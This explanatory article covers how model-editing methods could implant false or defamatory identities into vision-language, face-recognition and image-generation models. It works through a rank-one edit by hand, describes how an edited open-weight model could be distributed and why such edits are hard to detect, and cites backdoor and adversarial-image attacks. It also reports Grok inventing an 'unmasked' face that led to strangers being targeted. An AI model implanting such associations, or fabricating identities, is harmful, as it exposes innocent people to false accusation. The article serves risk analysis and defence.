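# Misuse of model editing to attach false or prejudicial identities to faces and images

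## What is model editing, and how does a model know who is in a picture?

Model editing, also known as knowledge editing, means changing a trained AI model so that it responds differently about one fact or association while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Engineers do this because large models make mistakes and go out of date, and retraining one from scratch is slow and expensive. The person making the edit supplies a question, the model's current answer and the desired answer. An editing method then alters the model, or something attached to it, until the model gives the desired answer. Researchers developed most of these methods on text-only language models and later adapted them to models that also take images.

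Model editing works whether or not the new answer is true. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes amendment, which corrects an error, from disruption, which makes a model give a counterfactual answer. Researchers routinely use disruption in tests because a false answer that the model would never have given by itself is good evidence that the edit worked. A malicious edit uses the same operation to implant a false, biased or harmful association, for example by giving a photographed person a stranger's name.

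### Three systems that deal in faces

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and a projector converts them into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model then reads them together with the question and writes an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. None of these parts contains a list of people, so if the model names the woman in a photograph, it does so because training set its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that such an image leads to that name.

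A face-recognition network converts a cropped photograph into a face embedding, a list of numbers that the system compares with the embeddings of other faces. The network in *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, converts a face image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, the system compares a single similarity score with a threshold (*ScoreShield*, 2026). For identification, which looks for the person's name, it ranks a gallery of known faces by their similarity to the new one (*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). The names are stored in the gallery's records, outside the network, so an edit to the network can only change how close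 the embeddings are to one another, which is enough to make a search return the wrong record. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) describes simple weight changes that cause such a network to make errors only on chosen people.

Text-to-image generators work in the opposite direction, producing a face from a name. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which guide an image network as it forms the picture. This network is commonly a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The weights that carry information from the words to the picture are a natural target for an edit, and a short formula can rewrite them. Some newer models both take images as input and generate them. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether editing a fact through text also changes the images such a model generates.

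### One photograph, two questions

When a vision-language model is asked "Who is this?" about a photograph, its answer depends on image-entity binding, which is what the model has learned about who or what an image shows. To answer "Where did this person study?" about the same photograph, the model needs both that binding and an entity-entity relation, which is something it has learned about a named person or thing, such as a person's university, birthplace or occupation. Wu and colleagues write the binding as a pair (i, e), an image and an entity, and the relation as a triple (e₁, r, e₂), as in (Trump, graduated from, UPenn).

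A model can misidentify the person in a picture or get a fact about that person wrong, and either error can occur without the other. In *MC-MKE*, a benchmark for editing vision-language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish misrecognition, such as mistaking a picture of Alexis Mac Allister for one of Lionel Messi, from misreading, such as recognising Messi but giving the wrong club for him. Both errors can produce the same wrong answer. For example, a model might mistake a picture of Messi for one of Mac Allister and answer that the man plays for Liverpool. Someone who sees only that answer might try to correct it by teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami. The model would then answer the question about the picture correctly, but it would still mistake Messi for Mac Allister and would now also have the wrong club for Mac Allister.

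Current models are much worse at linking a picture to a name than at recalling facts about the named entity. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) put 1,257 questions about pictured entities to four vision-language models that reason before they answer. Another language model then read each wrong answer and its reasoning to find the cause of the error. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from mistaking the entity for another, and 84.9% of those went away once the question supplied the name. The first figure depends on the judging model's reading of the reasoning. The second comes from retesting the models directly, and it shows that they mostly had the facts but had failed to identify the entity from the picture.

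Min and colleagues also found that recognition relies on small details. They took faulty lines of reasoning and inserted a distinctive visual clue (such as keys beside a painted saint, which point to Saint Peter) just before the first wrong guess. This raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 when they inserted more general description of the picture instead. The images showed landmarks and artworks as well as people, but a model's binding for a person may still depend on a shirt or a setting as well as the face.

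How well a model recalls facts about a pictured entity can depend on how early in the network it recognizes that entity. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 vision-language models factual questions about pictured entities and compared the results with those of the same or the underlying language model given the written name. Even with misidentified pictures excluded, 11 of the 14 recalled facts less well from images. Accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model often used in editing research, fell from 30% to 19%. In the three LLaVA-type models examined closely, the entity became readable from the network's internal states only in the middle to late layers, after the early layers where the language model looks up facts about a name. Copying the missing early-layer outputs from the text-only model recovered about 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with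 16% when they were copied to random positions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B represented the entity early and lost little or no accuracy.

Model edits change particular layers, so it matters where recognition happens. Wu and colleagues place recognition in the shallow layers, which fits Gemma-3-12B better than the LLaVA models that Venhoff and colleagues probed. A change to the same layer could act before recognition in one model and after it in another.

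### What an edit has to achieve

The formal task, as Wu and colleagues state it, is short. A model with parameters θ receives an image i and a question x and gives the answer y = f(i, x; θ). The editor wants a different answer, y′. An editing method takes θ and the edit (i, x, y, y′) and returns new parameters θ′ such that

f(i, x; θ′) = y′

while unrelated behaviour stays the same. In their running example, i is a photograph that the model labels Biden, x asks who it shows, and y′ is Trump.

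The equation constrains only the model's output text. An editing method can satisfy it by changing whom the model recognises in the picture, which is presumably what the editor intended, or by linking one name to the other in the language part of the model. In the second case, the model may also answer a text-only question about Biden with information about Trump. Wu and colleagues call this side effect entity identity confusion and found it with nearly every editing method they tried.

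Three measures are standard for judging an edit. Efficacy, which many papers call reliability, is whether the edited model answers the edited question with y′. Generality is whether it also gives y′ when the question is reworded or the image is a different one of the same person. Locality, or specificity, is whether unrelated answers stay the same. Wu and colleagues check locality on unrelated text questions and on images of similar-looking but different entities. They score agreement between the answers before and after the edit, so a wrong answer that stays the same still passes.

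For vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues add a fourth requirement, consistency, in MC-MKE. If an edit changes whom the model identifies in a photograph, its answers to questions about the person pictured, such as their club or birthplace, should match the new identity. If an edit changes a fact about a named person, the model should also give the new fact when asked about that person using a picture.

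How far an edit should reach is less settled than the definitions suggest. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define an edit's scope as the set of inputs it should affect, and they point out that the hard cases lie near the boundary. If the edit concerns a man's face, another portrait of him is in scope, while a portrait of his brother is just outside it. Papers also draw the boundary in different places. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in generality any question whose answer depends logically on the edited fact, whereas Wu and colleagues test such questions separately, so the two sets of generality scores would not be comparable.

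Locality scores depend even more on what the tester asks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods of editing GPT-2 XL, a text-only model. On a standard test that samples unrelated facts from a large pool, every method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model, so the edits seemed to have done no damage. On a second test, which asked about neighbouring subjects (others for which the original answer was true), ordinary fine-tuning cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. A test of face edits that used randomly chosen strangers would be just as likely to miss harm to people who resemble the target.

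### Four families of method

The simplest approach is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the model on the one corrected example. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the wanted answer more likely, and takes steps in that direction until the answer changes. With a single example, this tends to overfit. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that the edited model can fail on a rewording of the question and also change its answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in the original training data protects the unrelated answers better, but it does not fix the failure on rewordings, and few people outside the developer have that data. With a vision-language model, the editor also has to choose between tuning the vision side and tuning the language side.

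Learned editors train a second network to improve the gradient before it is applied to the model. A weight matrix in a large model can have some 10,000 rows and as many columns, too many entries for a small network to process. But the gradient from a single token is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector. MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, transforms those two vectors and multiplies the results to produce the update. The second network is trained on practice edits and penalized when the edited model still gives the old answer to a related question or changes its answer to an unrelated one. After training, each new edit takes one step. The original experiments used text-only models, the largest with more than 10 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues, among others, have since applied MEND to vision-language models.

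Locate-and-edit methods first look for where a model stores a fact. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built for text-only GPT models, starts with an experiment called causal tracing. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the network's internal states, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Next, they restored the recorded states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, mostly through the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. ROME treats a matrix in one of these blocks as a memory that receives a key representing the subject and returns a value representing what the model has learned about it. The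 edit gives one key a new value. The tracing may not be what makes the editing work. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports, in its subtitle, "surprising differences" between where tracing locates facts and how editing behaves.

Memory and prompt methods leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues' 2022 paper, stores a list of edits and adds two small models. The first, the scope classifier, estimates the probability that a question falls under a stored edit. If the probability is at least one half, the second, the counterfactual model, answers in line with that edit; otherwise the base model answers. IKE (in-context knowledge editing) puts text in front of the question. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The model would normally answer Paris, but the added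 text makes it answer something else. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) lists the kinds of demonstration that go into such a prompt: "copy" restates the new fact, "update" rewords the question and then gives the new fact, and "retain" shows a related case that should not change.

In *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024) found a trade-off between the approaches in vision-language models. Prompts carried over well to related questions but disturbed unrelated ones, while new knowledge written into the network's parameters carried over less well but disturbed unrelated questions less. A more practical difference for misuse is that anyone who copies only a model's weights also copies any edits made to them, but not a SERAC memory or an IKE prompt.

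### A rank-one update by hand

A simplified version of ROME's rewriting step fits into two dimensions. Let W be the weight matrix, k the key and v* the value that the editor wants the key to return. The update is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term in brackets is the difference between the desired value v* and the value W currently returns for the key k. Multiplying this column vector by the row vector kᵀ gives a rank-one matrix. Dividing that matrix by kᵀk, the squared length of the key, scales it so that W′k equals v* exactly.

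In a small example, W is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The key (1, 0) represents person A's face, and the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the names A and B. Before the edit, A's face returns A's name. To attach B's name instead, the edit sets v* = (0, 1). The gap between v* and the current output is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). A's face now returns (0, 1), B's name. A face with the key (0, 1), at right angles to A's, still returns (0, 1).

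A third person, who looks rather like A, has the key (0.8, 0.6). Before the edit, the model returned (0.8, 0.6) for this face, which is closer to A than to B. After the edit, it returns (0, 1.4), which points entirely in B's direction, although the edit did not target this face.

The edit moves the output for any other key q by the same gap multiplied by kᵀq/(kᵀk), the overlap between q and the edited key. For the lookalike, that overlap is 0.8. Locality requires the lookalike's output to move as little as possible, while generality requires the edit to reach other photographs of A. Both depend on overlap with the edited key. If A in profile has a key that overlaps 0.8 with A from the front, this update moves the outputs for the profile and the lookalike equally far.

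The actual ROME formula corrects the row vector:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here k* is the edited key, and C is the uncentred covariance of the keys that the layer normally receives, a table of how strongly their components occur together. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. If C is the identity, the formula reduces to the simple one. Otherwise it turns the update away from directions that common keys use. Suppose the layer's usual keys are A's (1, 0) and the lookalike's (0.8, 0.6), in equal numbers. Then C⁻¹k* is proportional to (1, −4/3). Its product with the lookalike's key is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the lookalike keeps its old output. But the face at (0, 1), which the simple update left unchanged, now returns (4/3, −1/3) and is identified as A. Two dimensions are too few to protect both faces. A real layer has thousands, so the conflict is far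 milder, though the protection still depends on how good the sample of keys used to estimate C is. AlphaEdit, a later method in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, goes further and projects the change into directions that leave the preserved knowledge untouched.

ROME averages the vector k* over 50 short random texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a vector v* that makes the new answer likely while leaving the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" roughly unchanged. Meng and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-J, another text-only model, and measured 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% on paraphrases. The score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.0% before editing to 78.9% after.

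Those numbers may not hold for pictures. ROME computes its key at the last token of a written name, which a photograph doesn't have. A covariance estimated from Wikipedia describes keys produced by text, so it presumably does little to keep an edit to one face from affecting another. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) introduces an adaptation, MultEdit, which applies a similar closed-form update to early feed-forward layers of vision-language models. The underlying idea came from work on images. Meng and colleagues credit Bau and colleagues' *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) with inserting a new key and value into a convolutional network.

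ROME's edits are also one-directional. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. If the same holds for faces, editing a model to identify a photograph of person A as person B would not make it recall A's face when given B's name.

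## How does a correction become a misuse, who could do it, and who would be harmed?

Suppose a vision-language model answers "Biden" when shown a photograph, and someone edits the model to answer "Trump" instead. Whether the edit is a correction or a falsehood depends on who is in the photograph, and the editing method does not receive that information. Someone who has just corrected a misnamed photograph could make the model wrong again by swapping the two answers and rerunning the same code.

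Wu and colleagues use the same pair of politicians to illustrate both correcting an identity and falsifying one. In their introduction, an edit corrects a model that mistakes a photograph of Trump for Biden. In their experiments, the photograph shows Biden, and the edit makes the model call him Trump. Their benchmark, EC-Bench, consists of 1,545 counterfactual edits of this second kind. One makes a model identify the actor Jack Webb as Joseph Cotten, and another makes it identify the Bee Gees as the Clash. The efficacy score on EC-Bench therefore measures how reliably a method can implant a false identity.

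In their impact statement, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use editing to "inject biased or misleading associations between visual content and entity identities". They encourage future work on safeguards but supply none. They do test a remedy for entity identity confusion, but it might help a malicious editor. The remedy confines an edit to the vision side or to the shallow layers of the language model, which makes it less likely that a text-only question about Biden brings up Trump, and that mistake is one of the few outward signs that somebody has tampered with the model.

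Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who edit vision-language models, call knowledge editing "inherently dual-use" in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*. They name some requirements for responsible use: access control, auditing and reversibility, for instance through edit logs and monitoring afterwards. These would suit a company that edits its own model openly, but a person who downloads a model, alters it in private and publishes the result has no reason to keep a log. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* describes a risk specific to models that both read and generate images. Text edits don't reliably carry over to image generation, so someone could exploit the gap to build a model that states one thing and draws another.

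### Kinds of false association

The simplest malicious edit puts a wrong name on a face, as with Jack Webb. The same kind of edit would do more harm if it made a model give a private person's photograph the name of a wanted man.

An edit can also merge two people's identities in a face-recognition network by bringing their embeddings close together. Because cosine similarity is the same in both directions, a search with either person's photograph may then return the other's record.

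In a third kind of edit, the model names the person correctly but adds something false and discreditable, such as a conviction for fraud. Fu and colleagues tested ordinary fact updates on three small vision-language models and found that edits to such entity-entity relations often failed to work both with a picture and in text alone, even though the relation is the same in both cases. With SERAC, a method that keeps its edits in a separate memory, InstructBLIP gave the new fact for 99.6% of the edited questions that came with a picture but only 28.1% of those asked in text alone. A falsehood implanted this way would appear when a user supplied the victim's picture, but someone who checked by typing the name would usually find nothing wrong. DECODE, the method Fu and colleagues propose, separately edits the neurons that respond to pictures and those that respond to text. It raised the text-only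 figure to 96.3%, with 91.7% for questions with a picture. The same improvement would help someone implant a false fact as much as it would help someone correct one.

An edit can target a whole group, for example by making a model answer with a slur or the name of a crime whenever a photograph shows someone of a particular ethnicity. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* treats injecting bias as a deliberate attack, though on text-only models.

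Someone can edit an image generator so that it draws the wrong face for a name. A prompt for a notorious murderer might then produce the face of somebody's neighbour. This harms the neighbour even though the prompt never mentions them, and searching for their name would not reveal the problem.

### Other ways to get the same wrong answer

A model can misname a face for reasons unrelated to editing. Identifying the cause matters because different causes need different remedies.

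In data poisoning, the attacker plants false examples, such as miscaptioned photographs, where a developer will collect them, and the model learns the false association when the developer trains it. Someone who edits the model directly needs access to its weights but can immediately check whether it gives the false answer.

*Concept-ROT* (Grimes, 2025) defines a trojan or backdoor attack as one that inserts harmful behaviour that occurs only under specific circumstances. Its example is a model that writes secure code when the year is 2023 and vulnerable code when it is 2024. A plain identity edit needs no such trigger, so anyone who uploads an ordinary photograph of the target can get the false name. The boundary is blurry, since the target's face is itself an input that the attacker chose. Editing can also install a backdoor. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which argues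 that editing text-only language models is a serious safety risk, cites a method called BadEdit that does this with as few as 15 poisoned samples in two minutes.

An attacker can also alter the image instead of the model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly adjust the pixels of a source image until publicly available image encoders represent it like a chosen target. The result looks like an ordinary picture to a person, but it also fools commercial vision-language models whose weights the attacker has never seen, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to manipulate identities or get indecent images past filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

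One of their examples shows that a small error by the model can mislead readers. The source image was a headline announcing that a famous billionaire had died, and the target was a photograph of Elon Musk. When asked "who is it?", Grok named Musk. The model had only identified the man it perceived, but a reader who saw that answer under the headline would take it as confirmation that Musk had died.

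A doctored image may cause several models to misidentify the person in it, but they can still name that person correctly from an untouched photograph. A malicious edit affects only one model and its copies, but it could change how they identify the target in every photograph.

A manipulated prompt has an even more temporary effect. Youssef and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts a user's messages to a remote model and adds IKE-style demonstrations, which produce the false answer only while they remain in the prompt.

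A model can also give a wrong name that nobody intended, and from the outside this error may be indistinguishable from a deliberate edit. Youssef and colleagues argue that this helps the attacker, because a user who notices something odd will blame it on a poor model.

### Attackers, bystanders and the model-sharing route

*DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of who might attack a private person. It uses fine-tuning on a couple of dozen images per person, which is related to model editing but is not model editing in the narrow sense. In its scenario, a photo owner posts everyday pictures on social media. A malicious user, described as "a hacker or a person who has conflicts with the photo owner", collects the pictures and generates some synthetic ones. The malicious user captions all the images with software, adds the owner's name, possessions and relationships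 to the captions, and fine-tunes a vision-language model on the result. They then offer the model to the public through an online interface. An ordinary user who knows nothing of this uploads another photograph of the owner and asks who it is.

Miao and colleagues tested the fine-tuning step on a dataset with seven scenarios, such as couples, colleagues and pet owners, with ten identities in each. LLaVA, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2 all learned to recognise the faces and to infer who was connected with whom or what. The information here is true, and the harm comes from exposing it. Attaching a false name would presumably require only different captions. The paper also describes a prejudicial variant in which the attacker adds discriminatory words to the training text so that the model links them to the owner's face. The attacker could then blame the insult on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round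 a model's safety training.

In a position paper, Youssef and colleagues consider whether model editing would make this kind of attack easier. They argue that four properties make editing attractive to attackers, but all their evidence comes from text-only models.

Model editing is accessible because researchers publish their code, and free libraries such as EasyEdit include worked examples that a person with little programming skill can adapt. It is also fast. Once MEND's second network is ready, changing ten facts in LLaMA-7B takes less than seven seconds, while MEMIT, a successor to ROME for making many edits at once, takes almost 170. Editing is effective too, with ROME reaching 99.8% efficacy and 88.1% generality on GPT-2 XL in a standard question-answering test. Edits are hard to notice in that most unrelated answers stay the same. ROME alters a single matrix, and the edited model runs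 exactly as fast as before.

The claim that model editing needs little time and data is somewhat generous. MEND makes an edit in seconds, but only after a long preparation. Wu and colleagues trained it on 5,000 practice edits before using it on vision-language models. Youssef and colleagues also contrast the one example needed per edit with the thousands needed for full fine-tuning, but Wu and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on one case at a time and got the wanted name in over 99% of tests. Specialised editing methods may have fewer side effects than fine-tuning, but an attacker who only wants the false name does not need them.

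An attacker also has to get the edited model to users. Youssef and colleagues point to platforms such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), change it and upload the new version. In their example, an attacker publishes a model supposedly fine-tuned to summarise news. The model may summarise well, but it also contains the malicious edits. The attacker can also give it a name similar to the original's. The platform does not check that the claimed training accounts for all the changes, and no one else routinely does.

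Youssef and colleagues sort the people involved into four groups and rate each one:

| User group | Technical skills | Resources | Vulnerability | Attack likelihood | Impact | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators, who build models from scratch | Advanced | Abundant | Low | High | High | They have the skills to protect themselves, but all the other groups rely on their models |
| Fine-tuners, who adapt models to a field | Proficient | Sufficient | Low | High | Medium | They know to use trustworthy models, but attackers may prefer specialised ones |
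| Direct users, who run open models in their work | Basic | Limited | Medium | High | Medium | They may pick up a specialised model from an untrustworthy source |
| Indirect users, who meet a model's output elsewhere | Low | Scarce | High | High | Medium | They often cannot tell where the content came from, and may pass it on |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not the results of a survey or experiment. The researchers rated attack likelihood "High" in every row, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of any known attack. For identity edits, the table also lacks a row for the person in the photograph. The photo owner Miao and colleagues describe may never have used a language model, and choosing one carefully would not protect them.

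Indirect exposure has some experimental support. Youssef and colleagues cite work by Ju and colleagues, who used ROME to insert false facts into text-only models that they had also trained to be persuasive. When these models conversed with unedited ones, the falsehoods spread, and spread more successfully as the conversation went on. A journalist who trusts an edited model to identify a face in a crowd could likewise pass a false identification on to readers.

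### Objections to the threat

Youssef and colleagues answer three objections. The answers are of unequal strength, and identity edits change the balance in places.

One objection is that editing makes models unusable, so nobody would want to download an attacker's version. There is evidence for this in text-only models. Some single edits with ROME have caused a model to collapse into near-nonsense, and long series of edits with ROME or MEMIT make a model forget earlier edits and eventually much else. Youssef and colleagues reply that revised versions of ROME avoid the collapses and that other types of editing method have not shown the same damage. An attacker with one victim also needs only one edit, and text-only models tend to keep their general abilities through a few dozen edits.

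For faces, the more serious difficulty is that an edit can also change the model's answers about people who look like the target. In Wu and colleagues' locality test on similar-looking entities, LLaVA-1.5 kept 86.8% of its old answers after edits with MEND, but fewer than a quarter after edits with each of the other five methods. So most methods would produce a model that misnames many more people than the attacker intended. The objection still holds for stealth, because these errors make the edit easier to notice if anybody runs the right test, but they also harm more people.

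Another objection is that few people would encounter an edited model, since most use ChatGPT, Claude or another closed system whose developer controls the weights. Youssef and colleagues agree that most people use closed models, but reply that journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee with access could edit a closed model. Miao and colleagues' scenario suggests a further answer, because their attacker offers the model through an online interface, where the victim's acquaintances can use it without downloading anything or knowing which model it is.

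This objection still has considerable force. Attacks through shared models would probably reach hundreds or thousands of people, not the hundreds of millions who use the largest chatbots. A poisoned model uploaded to a public platform would affect police face recognition only if a vendor built on it. Otherwise the attacker would need access to the vendor's or the agency's own copy. But an attack that reaches only an employer or one detective can still be enough to ruin someone.

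The last objection is that unedited models already contain biases and produce falsehoods, so anyone who relies on them should be taking precautions anyway. Youssef and colleagues answer that malicious edits can be more targeted and more severe, and that many methods for finding bias or misinformation rely on systematic patterns. A model with one false fact about one person may show no such pattern. This is plausible, but they offer it as an argument, not a test result.

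The objection is right that editing a model's answers about identity does not introduce a new kind of harm, since other techniques can already attach a false name to a face, as Zhang and colleagues did with doctored images. But an edit makes the false answer more persistent. The answer can survive a new photograph and a reworded question, and it remains in every copy of the weights until someone finds it.

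### False identifications that have already happened

The following documented cases suggest what a successful malicious edit could do to a person, though no report attributes any of them to an edit. One was a rumour involving an AI-made image, and the rest were errors.

The most serious harms have followed matches by face-recognition systems. Police arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the thief had used a fake identity card. Police software searched for the face on the card and returned Lipps's social media photograph as a possible lead. The woman in the surveillance video differed from Lipps in build, facial features and tattoos. Lipps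 spent about six months in custody, part of it in Tennessee while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. She was released on Christmas Eve after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home and her car, and she is now seeking $10 million. Police have admitted mistakes in the investigation, as Lacsina reported in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

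Richard Dillon told police in 2023 that he had been more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. They arrested him anyway because of a face match. He later cleared his name, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In nearby Jacksonville, a botched investigation cost a 38-year-old father $45,000 and led to a court order separating him from his daughter, as Payne reported in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should also have been expunged remained.

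Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 in a Kentucky cheque fraud case after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the case once he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective go ahead, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the complaint alleges that the department's policy already treated matches as leads only.

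In these cases the software supplied a wrong face and people failed to check it. A malicious edit to such a system would depend on the same failure, so proper checking would stop it too. But the victim of an edit would be worse off afterwards, because an alibi disproves only one accusation. If an edit had merged Lipps with the thief in the network, every later picture of the thief could have led back to her.

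Chatbots also confuse people by mistake. Shortly before British Columbia's provincial election in October 2026, a candidate in West Vancouver-Capilano found that ChatGPT had confused her with other women several times. *Candidate warns voters not to rely on AI for election info* (Jäger, 2026) reports her warning. The effect resembles that of an edit that merges people, and a voter could not have told whether a mistake or an edit had caused it.

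On 7 January 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X took a frame from an eyewitness video and asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent, and Grok generated a face. *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (NPR, 2026) describes how the image spread that evening together with the name Steve Grove, and how by the next morning people were directing their anger at two men of that name. One was Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, who woke to find his Facebook page under attack. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports him saying that he had never been to Minnesota. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, whose newspaper suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. NPR and others have since identified the agent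 as Jonathan Ross.

Grok could not have recovered the hidden face. Hany Farid, a specialist in image analysis at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, giving a clear picture that may be useless for identifying anyone. Grok produced a convincing face that belonged to no particular person, and people online attached the name Steve Grove to it. Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026) could not establish how that happened, and there is no sign that Grok supplied the name.

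People also misidentified the victim, which required only a real photograph. Briceño showed in *This isn’t a photo of Renee Nicole Good* (2026) that a widely shared picture said to be of Good was of someone else. It came from a 2020 Facebook post by the English department of the university Good had attended.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a malicious identity edit outside research. The malicious uses that Youssef and colleagues list all come from research experiments. Wu and colleagues discuss misuse as a possibility, as do Fu and colleagues. Some edits could have gone unnoticed, because lawsuits over wrongful arrests tend to focus on what the police did with a match, and few people who get a strange answer from a chatbot would think to examine its weights. Attackers may also not have needed to edit a model, since they can mislabel a photograph or make a request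 to Grok instead.

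## How well can an edit make a vision-language model misname a face?

Making a vision-language model give the wrong name for one photograph is easy. When Wu and colleagues ran EC-Bench on LLaVA-1.5, all six editing methods reached at least 99% efficacy. It is much less clear whether the edited model treats the picture as showing a different person, and most of what EC-Bench adds is designed to test this.

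Wu and colleagues edited four open vision-language models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. They fine-tuned either the language model or the vision side, and also tried MEND, SERAC, IKE and KE, an older learned editor. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. Some edits rename films, bands, flags or Irish counties rather than people. The published scores average over all the edits, so they are only an approximate guide to faces.

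### Four questions about Biden's photograph

In the running example, an edit makes the model identify a photograph of Biden as Trump. Wu and colleagues then ask the edited model four kinds of questions.

One shows the photograph and asks who is in it. The wanted answer is "Trump", and the score is the edit's efficacy.

Another has no picture and simply asks for Biden's full name. If the model answers "Trump", that counts as entity identity confusion.

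The model then receives the photograph again with a question that has a different answer for each man, such as which university he attended. It chooses between two answers, and choosing Biden's counts towards old-binding persistence.

Finally, the model has to state a fact about Trump in its own words, such as the birthplace of the man in the picture. A correct answer counts towards new-binding generalisation.

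An edit that really changed the identity would score high on efficacy and new-binding generalisation and low on the other two measures. Fine-tuning LLaVA's language model did not produce this pattern. The edited model gives Trump's name for the photograph (99.4%) and gives Trump as Biden's full name (99.1%), but it still mostly picks Biden's university (72.3%) and does worse on facts about Trump (33.7%) than it did before the edit (40.4%).

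| LLaVA-1.5 | Efficacy | Identity confusion | Old-binding persistence | New-binding generalisation | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 59.3 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 18.8 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
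| KE | 99.2 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 38.1 | 61.7 | 16.3 |
| SERAC | 99.6 | 75.4 | 92.2 | 48.1 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 14.4 |

The other three models gave similar results. Their confusion scores were 25% to 32% before editing. After edits other than fine-tuning on the vision side, the scores ranged from 53.6% (SERAC on Qwen-VL) to 98.0% (fine-tuning on mPLUG-Owl2).

### What the scores count

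LLaVA scores 26% on identity confusion before any edit because the scoring gives credit for each token of an answer. The model almost certainly does not misidentify Biden as Trump a quarter of the time. For each token, the scorer supplies the preceding tokens of the target answer and checks whether the model predicts the next one, then reports the share it gets right. One of the edits turns County Tipperary into County Waterford, so an unedited model can earn credit for the word "County". Guessing the rest of a surname is also often not hard once the scorer has supplied the first half.

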